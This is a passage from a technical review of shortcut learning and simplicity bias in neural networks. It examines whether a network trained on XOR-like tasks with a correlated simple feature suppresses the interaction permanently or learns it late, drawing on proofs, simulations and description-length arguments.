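(1 − q)/(1 + e^γ) + q/(1 + e^(−γ)).

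| Majority margin γ | Weight of a majority example | Weight of a minority example | Average weight, q = 0.1 | Average weight, q = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.315 | 0.274 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | not reached | 0.056 |
| 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.990 | not reached | 0.020 |

With a minority share of 10%, the network never reaches the larger margins by following x₃ alone. The two groups push w₃ in opposite directions, and it stops growing when their total weights are equal, at γ = log((1 − q)/q). This margin is 2.2 for a minority share of 10% and 4.6 for a share of 1%, and the weight of a majority example there is exactly q. The share of counterexamples therefore limits how far the suppression can go. For example, x₃ alone can give the majority a margin of 3 only if fewer than about 4.7% of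 the examples contradict the shortcut.

If there are no counterexamples (q = 0), the XOR component still grows a little. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified equations for a single neuron are easy to solve in this case, and they show that the XOR component grows by a factor of e^(γ/2) as the majority margin rises from 0 to γ. Tenfold growth requires a margin of 4.6, and by then every example's weight has fallen to 0.01 and training is very slow.

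Besides the loss, the growth of w₃ slows learning of the XOR. A neuron is pushed towards the XOR only on examples where the first two bits determine whether it is on. As w₃ grows, x₃ increasingly determines this alone. When w₃ is three times the typical size of the rest of the weighted sum, the first two bits are decisive about 1% as often as at the start. Qiu and colleagues prove a related result for parities. If each of a neuron's weights on the simple feature's bits is larger than all of its weights on the core feature's bits put together, the gradient on the core bits is zero. They point out that a small network could run out of free neurons this way and never learn the core feature.

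### The theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar turn this account into a proof about the whole of training. Their main result, Theorem 3.2, describes the network as the number of bits d grows. It assumes that

- the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d;
- the starting weights are small, with θ below a high power of 1/log d but no smaller than some power of 1/d;
- the width p is well above (log d)⁵ and at most a power of d;
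- the learning rate is well below 1/(log d)³;
- each batch has many more than d·(log d)⁶/θ² fresh examples.

Then, with a probability that tends to 1, the network's accuracy after T steps tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. T is proportional to log(d)/η or slightly less, depending on θ. The same network takes about as long to learn the XOR when no shortcut is present.

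Most of the T steps belong to Phase II, when the loss weights take effect. The proof follows the shortcut until the average margin reaches about log log d, where the weight of a majority example is about 1/log d. The shortcut must still be growing at that point, so the minority share has to be smaller than 1/log d. This bound isn't very small even for large inputs (22% for a hundred bits and 7% for a million), but the theorem is about a limit in which the share goes to zero.

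The comparison with learning XOR alone is only approximate. If θ shrinks like a power of 1/log d, as in Glasgow's theorem, T falls short of log(d)/η by a factor of log log d. If θ shrinks like a power of 1/d, the number of steps matches, but the batches must be much larger, and LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that such small starting weights slow down the XOR further. This second case is still notable because the network gets far more examples than XOR alone requires and doesn't learn it.

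The theorem describes the network after T steps and doesn't cover further training. The failure it describes barely affects average accuracy, because a network that copies x₃ is wrong on a fraction q of ordinary test data, and q tends to zero. On the minority group, however, the network does much worse than guessing, even though a perfect rule was available throughout.

### The simulation

LaBonte and Muthukumar illustrate the phases with a network of 10 neurons, d = 100, a minority share of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and θ = 0.01. For each neuron, they plotted the size of the XOR component, the weight on x₃ and the weight on everything else. Some of the weights on x₃ shrank to zero and changed sign. They then grew exponentially past all the other components. Their growth later levelled off but did not reverse, while the XOR components stayed very small. The same network learned the XOR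 when trained without the shortcut.

A shortage of data can't explain this, because the network received 5,000 fresh examples at every step. The network was also large enough, since four neurons are enough for XOR.

The run illustrates the mechanism more than it tests the theorem. Taken as plain numbers, the theorem's conditions would require a width well above 2,000 and batches of more than nine billion examples at d = 100. The phases appear anyway, which suggests that the early dynamics hold under weaker conditions than the proof requires. LaBonte and Muthukumar showed the same phases with 1,000 bits, once with 100 neurons and once with 10 neurons and much smaller starting weights. They didn't report how much results varied between random starts. Also, if the XOR component stays small throughout a plot, we can't tell whether the network will learn it later or never.

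### Gradient starvation, the earlier form of the argument

The idea that one feature can use up the gradient for another is older than the XOR proof. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named it gradient starvation. In their model, every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction r of them also contain a rarer one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify the class. Training stops when the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ to the right answer on every example of the class. They prove that the network's confidence on an input with only the rare feature is then at most

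1/(1 + e^(−r·log((1 − δ)/δ))).

If one example in ten has the rare feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, this bound is 72%.

Much of this bound comes from how often each feature occurs rather than from starvation. The proof uses only the fact that the weight on the common feature grows at least 1/r times as fast as the weight on the rare one. That would also be true if every example kept its full weight in the gradient throughout training, because the common feature occurs 1/r times as often. The logistic loss widens the gap and slows the growth of both weights before the rare feature can catch up.

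Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard network on photographs of cats and dogs, after brightening all the dog pictures and darkening all the cat pictures. The network was 100% accurate on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% accurate on unaltered ones. The training pictures still contained all the usual differences between cats and dogs, but the network had learned too little about them to do better than chance.

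*Gradient Starvation* (2020) generalises the idea. It starts with a two-dimensional task in which the two classes form interlocking curves. A network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. If the classes are moved slightly apart, so that a straight line can just separate them, the network relies on only one coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary.

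The theory in *Gradient Starvation* treats the network as linear in its parameters, which is a good approximation for very wide networks whose hidden features barely change. The network's response to the training data then splits into separate directions, which the paper calls features, each with a strength sᵢ. Let zⱼ* be the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

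dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

in other words, if making feature i stronger reduces the final response to feature j. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength when the same examples contain both, in a simplified case where the overlap is small.

Unlike the XOR theorem, this result concerns the solution that minimises the loss with weight decay, so stopping training too early does not fully explain why the weaker feature is suppressed. The result also assumes that the features are fixed from the start. An XOR would appear in this framework as a weak direction, but the framework leaves out how neurons come to compute it, which is where simpler features get their head start.

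If large margins cause the neglect, penalising large outputs should let the other features develop. *Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs. The paper tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. A network trained on grey digits, with no colour to rely on, reached 73.0%. The penalised network had still learned the colour, but it was less confident in it, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

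The penalty also raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40% to 83% in a collection of celebrity photographs in which very few blond people are men, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. These gains are better evidence for the suppression account than another demonstration of the bias would be, because they come from changing the supposed cause. Their size is harder to interpret, because the digit experiment used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, and the photograph experiment needed four separately tuned settings. None of the tasks involved a controlled interaction like XOR.

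### Which assumptions the argument needs

Even a weak correlation can give the shortcut a head start. At d = 100, the initial pull towards x₃ is larger than the pull towards the XOR until the minority share reaches about 46%, when the shortcut is barely better than a coin flip. A larger initial pull doesn't guarantee that the shortcut stays ahead, but LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of Phase I, up to the point where the network's predictions follow x₃, holds for any fixed minority share below one half.

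The extreme correlation matters in Phase II. Qiu and colleagues calculated the gradient left for the core feature when one part of the network makes the best possible use of the simple feature and the rest still outputs almost nothing. It is 4q(1 − q) times what it would be without the simple feature, where q is the minority share. This is 36% for a share of 10% and 4% for a share of 1%. The gradient vanishes only as the share goes to zero, and in LaBonte and Muthukumar's own simulations with a large enough constant share, the network does eventually learn the XOR. So for ordinary correlations and fresh data, their argument supports the claim that the simple feature slows learning of the XOR much better than the claim that it prevents it.

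The suppression can go further when the training set is fixed. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input always predicted the label, another was ten times larger but predicted it only 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model fitted every training example, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. But its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the large input was wrong 90% of the time. The model had used the large input to fit most of the training examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions.

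Memorising the exceptions removes the limit on suppression shown in the table above. On fresh data, the exceptions keep a high weight because the network keeps getting them wrong. In a fixed training set, the network can use noise to fit them, and their weight then falls towards zero like that of the other examples. Puli and colleagues prove that logistic regression favours the shortcut in this way when the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs to fit the exceptions. This can happen even with fewer inputs than examples. Something similar probably happened in Shah and colleagues' noisy slab task.

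The experiment also shows that shortcut reliance under the logistic loss doesn't require a hidden layer. The XOR version of the argument does require one, because a linear model cannot represent an XOR, and because the small initial pull comes from ReLU neurons, which must already be partly aligned with the XOR to learn more of it. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers only two-layer networks, but Qiu and colleagues report that deeper networks behaved the same way in their experiments with parities.

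Small starting weights matter mainly because they affect how neurons come to align with the shortcut. If the weights are small enough, neurons turn towards a few favoured directions before they have grown much. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) proves this for well-separated classes, where each neuron turns towards the positive or the negative examples according to the sign of its output weight. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the result to classes that no straight line separates, as in XOR. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) describes how neurons that may start out pointing in every direction end this early stage pointing in only a few. If one feature pulls on the neurons ten times more strongly than another, most of them are likely to align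 with it.

Larger starting weights would not necessarily help the network learn the XOR, and they didn't help in Shah and colleagues' slab tasks. If the weights are so large that they hardly change direction during training, the network behaves like a kernel method and needs far more examples to learn an XOR. The theory of gradient starvation applies to networks of this kind.

It is less clear that the suppression is ever permanent. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear models trained with the logistic loss on linearly separable classes. The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. Their direction approaches the one with the largest margin on the hardest examples, regardless of the starting point or the order in which the model learned its features. In such a model, a feature that lost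 its gradient early still ends up with whatever role it has in the maximum-margin solution.

Gradient descent could take a very long time to reach the maximum-margin direction. For nearly all data sets, the distance to that direction shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. In the task Puli and colleagues studied, more training would not help, because the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut. Neither result settles the question for XOR, because a network with a hidden layer can reach different solutions depending on what its neurons learned first.

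## The view that the interaction is learned late and not lost

A network that relied on the simple feature at first can still learn the XOR when fresh data keep including counterexamples to that feature. On this view, the simple feature makes the network need more training time and examples but doesn't stop it from learning the interaction.

### Simple functions first

Networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones on ordinary data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on four yes-or-no tasks, such as telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10 photographs, and compared each network with a linear classifier as training went on. They measured the information I(F;Y), in bits, that the network's answers F provide about the labels Y. The part of this that the linear classifier's answers L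 can account for is

μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L),

where the last term is the information that F adds once L is known. If μ equals I(F;Y), the network's answers add nothing to the linear classifier's.

In the first phase of training, μ stayed close to I(F;Y) until the network performed about as well as the linear classifier. On the task of separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels at the end of this phase. A classifier with the same accuracy but random errors would have accounted for only 31%, so the early network was close to a linear function and not just as accurate as one.

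Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern beyond the linear stage when they compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each shallower network accounted for most of the 18-layer network's information up to some point in training and then levelled off, although the stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks.

After the first phase, μ stayed level while the network's total information kept rising. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that the network retains the linear classifier, but μ doesn't show whether the network still uses it. If a network's answers are all correct, μ equals I(L;Y) by definition, even if the network has replaced the linear rule with a different one. The steady μ does show that the network learned something more complex without losing the accuracy it already had. None of the four tasks contained a controlled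 interaction, so the results don't show how long this takes for an XOR.

### Interactions with steps leading up to them

A network learns some interactions much faster because lower-order terms lead up to them. The standard example is a staircase function,

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …,

in which each term adds one new bit to the term before it.

In the two-term version, x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂ has zero correlation with the function over all inputs, so at first a network can learn only x₁. If a neuron then puts so much weight on x₁ that it is active only when x₁ = +1, the function equals 1 + x₂ on the examples that activate it, which correlates with x₂. For this neuron, the interaction has become a first-order association, and the gradient pushes its weight on x₂ in a consistent direction. With a third term, learning x₂ would do the same for x₃.

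Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turn this into a measure of difficulty, which they call the leap. To find it, we put the function's terms in the order that keeps the jumps smallest and take the largest number of new bits that any term adds. A staircase has a leap of 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, and a bare k-parity has a leap of k. For functions that depend on only a few of d inputs, they conjecture that SGD needs time of about

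d^max(leap, 2),

up to logarithmic factors. They proved a version of this for one class of functions, with Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks and some technical conditions on how SGD runs. In the proof, the network picks up the relevant inputs in sequence, with a plateau before each jump.

With 100 inputs and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 10⁴ operations for a ten-bit staircase and 10²⁰ for a ten-bit parity. The exponent never falls below 2, so a two-bit XOR has the same exponent as a staircase, and the staircase's advantage over a bare parity begins at three bits. The exponent of 2 for XOR fits Glasgow's result, since processing about d examples of d bits each also takes about d² operations.

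A competing feature on separate bits doesn't provide a step of this kind. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's task, the label is the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and x₃ is the shortcut. Even among the examples with x₃ = +1, neither x₁ nor x₂ alone correlates with the label, so a neuron that has already learned x₃ gets no extra push towards either of them. Qiu and colleagues derived the general rule that, if two features use separate bits and each is balanced between true and false, the label correlates with the parities that make up each feature but never with a parity that mixes bits from both.

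### Measuring the delay

Qiu and colleagues also measured how much a competing feature slows a network's learning. Their core feature always gives the correct label. The simple feature uses separate bits, usually has a lower degree, and agrees with the label on all but a minority fraction q of the examples. They ran one version with two parities and another with two staircases, taking the sign of each staircase to get a two-valued feature.

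The main experiments used a two-layer network of 100 neurons, trained with SGD on fresh examples in batches of 64, with 10,000 examples per epoch. Learning time was the number of epochs until the network's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, equivalent to 97.5% accuracy, on test data in which the simple feature was useless.

Simpler competing features generally caused longer delays in learning the core feature. This pattern was clear for staircases and varied little between runs. For parities, the learning time varied a lot between runs when the competing feature was highly predictive and fairly complex. Even a competing feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning.

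The minority share made little difference until it fell to about 20%. Below that, the number of epochs needed rose sharply. For parities, learning became much slower once the share was below 10%. But even at 1%, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two causes for the threshold. The first is that the simple feature's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only if the simple feature is predictive enough. The second is that a highly predictive simple feature is harder for neurons to unlearn. We can check the first cause with their formula for the initial gradients. With inputs of about 20 bits and a ten-bit parity as the core feature, a simple feature that is a four-bit parity starts with the larger gradient whenever the minority share is below about 48%. For an eight-bit parity, the cutoff is about 18%. The first cause could therefore explain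 a threshold near 20% only when the two features are almost equally complex.

There may not be a real threshold at all. Once part of the network makes the best use of the simple feature, the gradient towards the core feature is 4q(1 − q) times its usual size, as the previous section described. If learning takes longer in inverse proportion, the delay grows smoothly but looks like a sudden rise:

| Minority share | Gradient left for the core feature | Learning time, relative to no competition |
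| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 96% | 1.04 |
| 30% | 84% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 5% | 19% | 5.3 |
| 1% | 4% | 25 |

These multiples are only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that the network finishes learning the simple feature before it makes any progress on the core feature. This assumption fits the parity experiments well, but in the staircase experiments the network learned both features at the same time.

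### Separate neurons for each feature

The network can learn the core feature late because some neurons never specialize in the simple one. Qiu and colleagues tracked the weights of individual neurons at a minority share of 10%, with parities of four and ten bits and with staircases of degree 7 and 14. Some neurons quickly developed large weights on the simple feature's bits, and almost all of these kept them. The neurons that later learned the core feature had not shown this early spike. In a four-layer network trained on staircases, the separation between the two groups continued from layer to layer, and core-feature neurons relied mainly on core-feature neurons in the layer below.

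The network therefore doesn't have to unlearn its simple solution before it can learn the core feature, and the simple feature may remain afterwards. With a minority share of about 40%, the weights of the simple feature's neurons shrank as the network learned the core feature, but they stayed large through long training, even with weight decay, when the simple feature was highly predictive.

A network that minimises the logistic loss should in fact keep some reliance on the simple feature. Suppose the core feature contributes a margin of γ_c on every example, and the simple feature adds γ_s on the majority and subtracts it on the minority. Up to a constant factor, the average loss is

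(1 − q)·log(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + q·log(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s)).

When γ_c is zero, the best value of γ_s is log((1 − q)/q), the margin at which the shortcut stopped growing in the previous section. Setting the derivative to zero shows that as γ_c grows without limit, the best value approaches ½·log((1 − q)/q), not zero as Qiu and colleagues write. At a minority share of 10%, it falls from 2.2 to 1.1.

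Late in training, the simple feature no longer changes any answers, because γ_c is much larger. The simple feature still makes the network slightly more confident on majority examples and slightly less confident on minority ones. Weight on the simple feature at this stage therefore isn't evidence that the network has failed to learn the interaction.

### Why the XOR keeps growing at a constant minority share

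LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose theorem is the strongest argument for suppression, also studied what happens when the minority share stays constant. The shortcut then stops growing once it reaches an equilibrium, while the XOR continues to grow.

At the equilibrium, each group of examples has a total weight of q(1 − q) in the gradient. Their contributions to the shortcut weight's gradient cancel, but their contributions towards the XOR add up to 2q(1 − q). This sum is small when counterexamples are rare, but it is always positive, and an XOR component that grows by a constant percentage per step eventually becomes large.

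To estimate how long this takes, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduced the network to a single idealised neuron. Let s be its XOR component, w the size of its shortcut weight and a its output weight. They assume that |a| always equals w. The margin is |a|(s + w) on majority examples and |a|(s − w) on minority examples. If s is zero, w settles at √γ*, where γ* = log((1 − q)/q). From there a small s grows exponentially at the rate

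R = 2q(1 − q)·γ*,

where the factor γ* comes from the square of the output weight. If s starts at s₀ and the learning rate is η, their Lemma 5.1 puts the point where the XOR component overtakes the shortcut weight at

log(√γ*/s₀) / (ηR) steps.

With the settings of their simulations, a typical XOR component starts at about 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.05. Putting these values into the formula gives:

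| Minority share | Total push towards the XOR, 2q(1 − q) | Steps for the XOR component to double | Steps until it overtakes the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 35 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 150 | 1,690 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 1,000 | 11,400 |

With counterexamples a hundred times rarer, the interaction takes about thirty times longer to learn, measured from when the shortcut reaches equilibrium. Reaching that equilibrium adds roughly 220 to 250 steps if the shortcut weight starts at 0.01.

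The formula helps explain why the theorem and this calculation reach opposite conclusions. In the theorem, the minority share shrinks to zero, and the result describes the network after at most about log(d)/η steps. If the formula still holds for a shrinking share, the overtaking time exceeds this limit by a factor of about 1/(q·log(1/q)), which grows without bound. The theorem would then describe the network before the XOR catches up.

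The simulations support the general picture. When the minority share was large enough, several neurons learned the XOR at around step 500, and the shortcut weights shrank but did not vanish. The average margin on the minority group rose from negative to positive, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The neurons again split into separate sets for the two features, and more of them learned the XOR when counterexamples were more common.

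LaBonte and Muthukumar's lemma implies that, without any XOR component, the idealised shortcut weight rises steadily towards its equilibrium without overshooting. It falls only when a growing XOR component pushes it down. This suggests that the shortcut's decline is mostly a result of learning the XOR, and that the XOR can grow without that decline. LaBonte and Muthukumar had instead expected the shortcut weight to overshoot its equilibrium and then fall, which would weaken the suppression and let the XOR grow.

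One important flaw of the single-neuron model is that it puts both features in one neuron, whereas the simulated networks learned them in separate neurons. The model also ties the output weight to the shortcut weight, so a weak shortcut leaves the neuron with a small output weight, which slows down everything it learns. As a result, the formula gives about 660 steps for a minority share of 40%, longer than for 10%, even though the shortcut is much weaker at 40%. The step counts are therefore useful for seeing how the delay grows as counterexamples become rare, but not as predictions for a real network. A proof for a full network with a constant minority share is still missing.

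### A proof that the bias grows during training

In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that simplicity bias on XOR-like data becomes more extreme late in training. This seems to conflict with the view that networks learn the interaction late.

The data points lie in four tight clusters. The positive class has two clusters on the first axis, on opposite sides of the origin, and the negative class has two on the second axis. This is the usual XOR pattern rotated by 45 degrees. The network starts with very small weights and trains on a fixed dataset by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

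While the weights are small, the neurons hardly affect one another. Each one moves according to

G(v) = (1/2n) Σ yᵢ·σ(v·xᵢ),

which measures how well a neuron with input weights v separates the classes. (The paper uses a slightly smoothed version of the ReLU function σ.) The neurons that reach the directions where |G| is largest grow fastest, and the rest stay negligible. On the XOR-like data there are four such directions, one through each cluster. However many neurons the network has, it then behaves almost like a network with four.

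The late-training result concerns the limit of infinite time. As the weights keep growing, the network's overall direction approaches the four-neuron solution, and the share of the weights belonging to anything else goes to zero. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as the network forgetting all features except those it learned at the beginning. The proof assumes that the four-neuron network itself converges to a particular balanced solution. They didn't prove this in general, but they showed that the solution is a local optimum for the margin and that small simulations converge to it. In a further simulation, almost all of the 4,096 neurons ended up pointing in the four directions.

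In this proof, the network keeps the features that compute the XOR. It is biased towards using four directions rather than spreading its weights over many. The data are symmetric, so no single input correlates with the label, and the network has no simple feature to learn instead. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network loses an interaction when a simpler feature competes with it.

Their image experiment does include a competing feature. They joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, as Shah and colleagues had done, but used all ten classes and always matched each digit to its photograph's class. They trained an 18-layer image network for 256 epochs, starting from weights 32 times smaller than usual. At intervals, they fitted a linear readout to the network's last hidden layer, using pictures whose digits and photographs no longer matched.

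The readout identified the photograph's class at most about 45% of the time, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Between epochs 64 and 256, the readout's accuracy dropped by about 8 percentage points, but only when a mild penalty kept its weights small. Without the penalty, accuracy held up, but the readout needed weights about 50 times larger. The information about the photographs was still present, but it had become faint relative to the information about the digits.

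### Whether the results conflict

The theory and experiments are consistent once we account for the share of examples that contradict the shortcut. In the image experiment, the digit always predicts the label, so the network's reliance on this shortcut never reaches an equilibrium and grows with longer training. When the data is fresh and a constant share of it contradicts the shortcut, some gradient towards the interaction always remains, and the network can learn the interaction if it trains for longer.

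The harder case is a fixed training set that contains counterexamples. Qiu and colleagues repeated their parity experiments with fixed sets of 20,000 and 40,000 examples. Many runs with 20,000 examples ended with a low correlation with the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 examples, the final network was much worse when the minority share was below about 10%. The same network had learned the same kind of feature from a continuous supply of new examples, even at a share of 1%.

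The results of Shah and colleagues' noisy slab task, which also used a fixed training set, are hard to explain as only a delay too. The networks had memorised most of the exceptions, so they had little gradient left for learning the slabs. The evidence that networks eventually learn the interaction comes mainly from training on fresh examples, where they can't reduce their loss by memorising.

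## The view that the simple feature is the right choice when data are limited

Neglecting an interaction may be justified when a network is trained on a small, fixed data set. There are many more pairs of inputs than single inputs, so some pairs will fit the labels by luck. A few hundred examples can therefore be strong evidence for a rule about one input but only weak evidence for a rule about two. On this view, relying on the simple feature is statistically sound, and a network should switch to the interaction once the data set is large enough to support it.

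### Why chance interactions are common

With N inputs, there are N single-input rules, N(N − 1)/2 pairs that could form an XOR, and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples that could form a three-bit parity. For N = 100, that is 100 single inputs, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

Suppose we test all of these on 300 examples with balanced labels and keep any rule that matches the label, or its opposite, at least 60% of the time. An irrelevant rule passes with probability about 0.0006. Suppose also that exactly one rule of each kind is real and has a predictivity of 0.6, so it passes about half the time.

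| Kind of rule | Candidates | Irrelevant rules expected to pass | Chance that a passing rule is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single input | 100 | 0.06 | 89% |
| XOR of two inputs | 4,950 | 3 | 14% |
| Parity of three inputs | 161,700 | 100 | 0.5% |

If a single input and an XOR pass a test with the same score, the single input is probably real and the XOR is probably a coincidence, because there are many more possible XORs. The problem gets worse when interactions involve more inputs. *Epistasis*, a review of how geneticists search for interacting genes, counts about 50 million pairs and 200 billion triples among 10,000 genetic variants.

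But more data solves this problem fairly quickly. A real rule with a predictivity of 0.6 matches the best of its irrelevant rivals after about 180 examples if it is a single input, 360 if it is an XOR and 530 if it is a three-bit parity. There are about 1,600 times as many triples as single inputs, but a triple needs only three times as much data because the number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That number also falls quickly as the rule becomes more predictive, so an XOR with a predictivity of 0.9 needs only about two dozen examples.

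In genetics, the simulations in *Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association* showed that about 1,500 people are enough to detect interacting variants that explain 5% of the variation in a trait. Many geneticists had assumed that testing all pairs was a waste of time because of the number of comparisons, but it sometimes found variants that testing each one alone would miss. Screening variants individually beforehand made the search less powerful.

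### The assumption that interactions are weaker

Statisticians are also cautious about interactions because they expect them to be small. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that in a balanced experiment, the estimated difference between a treatment's effects in two groups has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, so detecting it equally reliably takes 4² = 16 times as many subjects.

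The post presents "half as large" as an assumption. If the treatment works in only one of the groups, detecting the interaction takes no more data than detecting the average effect. Likewise, detecting an XOR takes no more data than detecting an equally predictive single input, because in ±1 notation their correlations with the label have the same standard error. The rule of sixteen therefore doesn't justify ignoring an XOR that is the better predictor.

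Whether a rule counts as an interaction also depends on which variables the data set records. Suppose a data set has columns for x₁ and z = x₁x₂ but not for x₂. The XOR of x₁ and x₂ is then a first-order rule, and x₂ itself is an interaction, since x₂ = x₁z. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the choice of language is part of a learner's bias. It considers two reasons to trust such a bias. The world may tend to produce data that are simple in the relevant sense, or people may collect and organise data in ways that make simple patterns available. Either could be true of most data sets but not of a particular one.

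There is some evidence that the best amount of simplicity bias varies between tasks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for activation functions that would improve a network's accuracy on new data. For image classification, the functions they found were barely better than ReLU. On 16 tabular data sets, the new functions helped networks learn more complex rules and closed the usual accuracy gap between networks and decision trees.

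### Paying for a rule in bits

Marty and colleagues turn the statistical defence into a quantitative prediction with a two-part code. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs, and a sender who must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a rule and then send whatever the receiver still needs to correct the rule's predictions. The total cost is

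L(rule) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x),

where L(rule) is the number of bits that describe the rule, p(y|x) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label, and the sum runs over the training examples. The cost of the rule is fixed, while the cost of the labels grows in proportion to the number of examples. A cheap, inaccurate rule can therefore win on a small data set, and a more expensive, accurate one will win on a large data set.

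Suppose a simple rule has a predictivity of 0.8 and a more complex one has a predictivity of 0.9. By the formula for h(p) given earlier, they leave 0.722 and 0.469 bits of uncertainty per label, so the complex rule saves 0.253 bits per example. If it takes C more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description once there are more than C/0.253 examples, or about 4C.

We can estimate C with the simplest code, which just names the relevant inputs. Naming one input out of 100 takes log₂(100) = 6.6 bits, and naming a pair takes log₂(4,950) = 12.3 bits. The XOR therefore takes 5.6 more bits to name than the single input, and it becomes the better choice after 23 examples. Even a ten-bit parity takes only 44 bits to name, so it would become a better choice than the single input after 148 examples.

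With this code, the single input alone is not the best choice at any sample size. Up to 23 examples, sending the labels without a rule takes the fewest bits. From 24 examples, using the XOR takes fewer bits than either sending the labels without a rule or using the single input. After about 60 examples, adding the single input to the XOR reduces the total further, if their errors are independent. (These figures leave out the few bits needed to describe how predictive each rule is.) Neglecting a strong XOR for long is justified only if the penalty for using it is far larger than the number of bits needed to name it.

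### Measuring the cost of a rule for a network

Marty and colleagues measure how hard a feature is for the network itself to learn, rather than counting the bits needed to name the relevant inputs. They use a method called prequential coding, in which they train the network on the first few examples, use it to predict the next ones, add those to the training set and repeat. Early predictions are poor, so the early labels take more bits to encode than they would with the final network. The sum of these extra bits is their estimate of L(rule), which is small if the network learns the rule from few examples.

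This can give very different answers from naming the inputs. Suppose a network guesses until it has 500 examples, then follows an XOR with a predictivity of 0.9. Each of the first 500 labels takes 0.531 more bits to encode than a later one, which adds about 266 bits for the XOR. If the same network needs only 50 examples to learn the single input with a predictivity of 0.8, that rule adds 14 bits. The XOR needs about 1,000 examples to make up the difference, compared with 23 when naming the inputs. With fewer than 1,000 examples, ignoring the XOR can be the right choice by this measure, even if the network could learn it on its own from 500.

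The method has some theoretical support. Arguments like those in *The description length of deep learning models* rely on the claim that the extra bits measure the network's complexity. That claim was a heuristic until Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*.

Researchers have shown that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected number of extra bits is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe its trained weights.

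### How closely networks followed the prediction

Marty and colleagues tested the account on pictures of handwritten digits, which the network classifies by whether the digit is at least 5. Each picture belongs to one of two groups, called environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are swapped.

In their first scenario, three quarters of the pictures come from one environment, so colour has a predictivity of 0.75. The digit's shape always gives the right label but is harder to learn. Colour leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty per label, so using shape instead removes about 811 bits of uncertainty for every 1,000 examples. The theory predicts that networks will rely on colour when the training set is small and on shape when it is larger.

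The second scenario contains a true interaction. The two environments are equally common, so colour alone does not correlate with the label, and random label flips limit the digit's predictivity to 0.85. A column of pixels at the edge of each picture shows one of 100 patterns, 50 for each environment. The pattern alone does not correlate with the label either, but the label is the XOR of colour and environment, so a network that learns which patterns belong to which environment can always predict it correctly. The theory predicts that networks will use the digit's shape first and the interaction only when the training set is large.

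Marty and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on training sets of many sizes and used a scrambling test to see which feature each network relied on. The networks switched features in the predicted order in both scenarios. Making the simpler feature less predictive made the switch happen earlier, and adding more patterns to memorise delayed it. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The points also lay close to the line where the two are equal, so the predictions had no large constant error.

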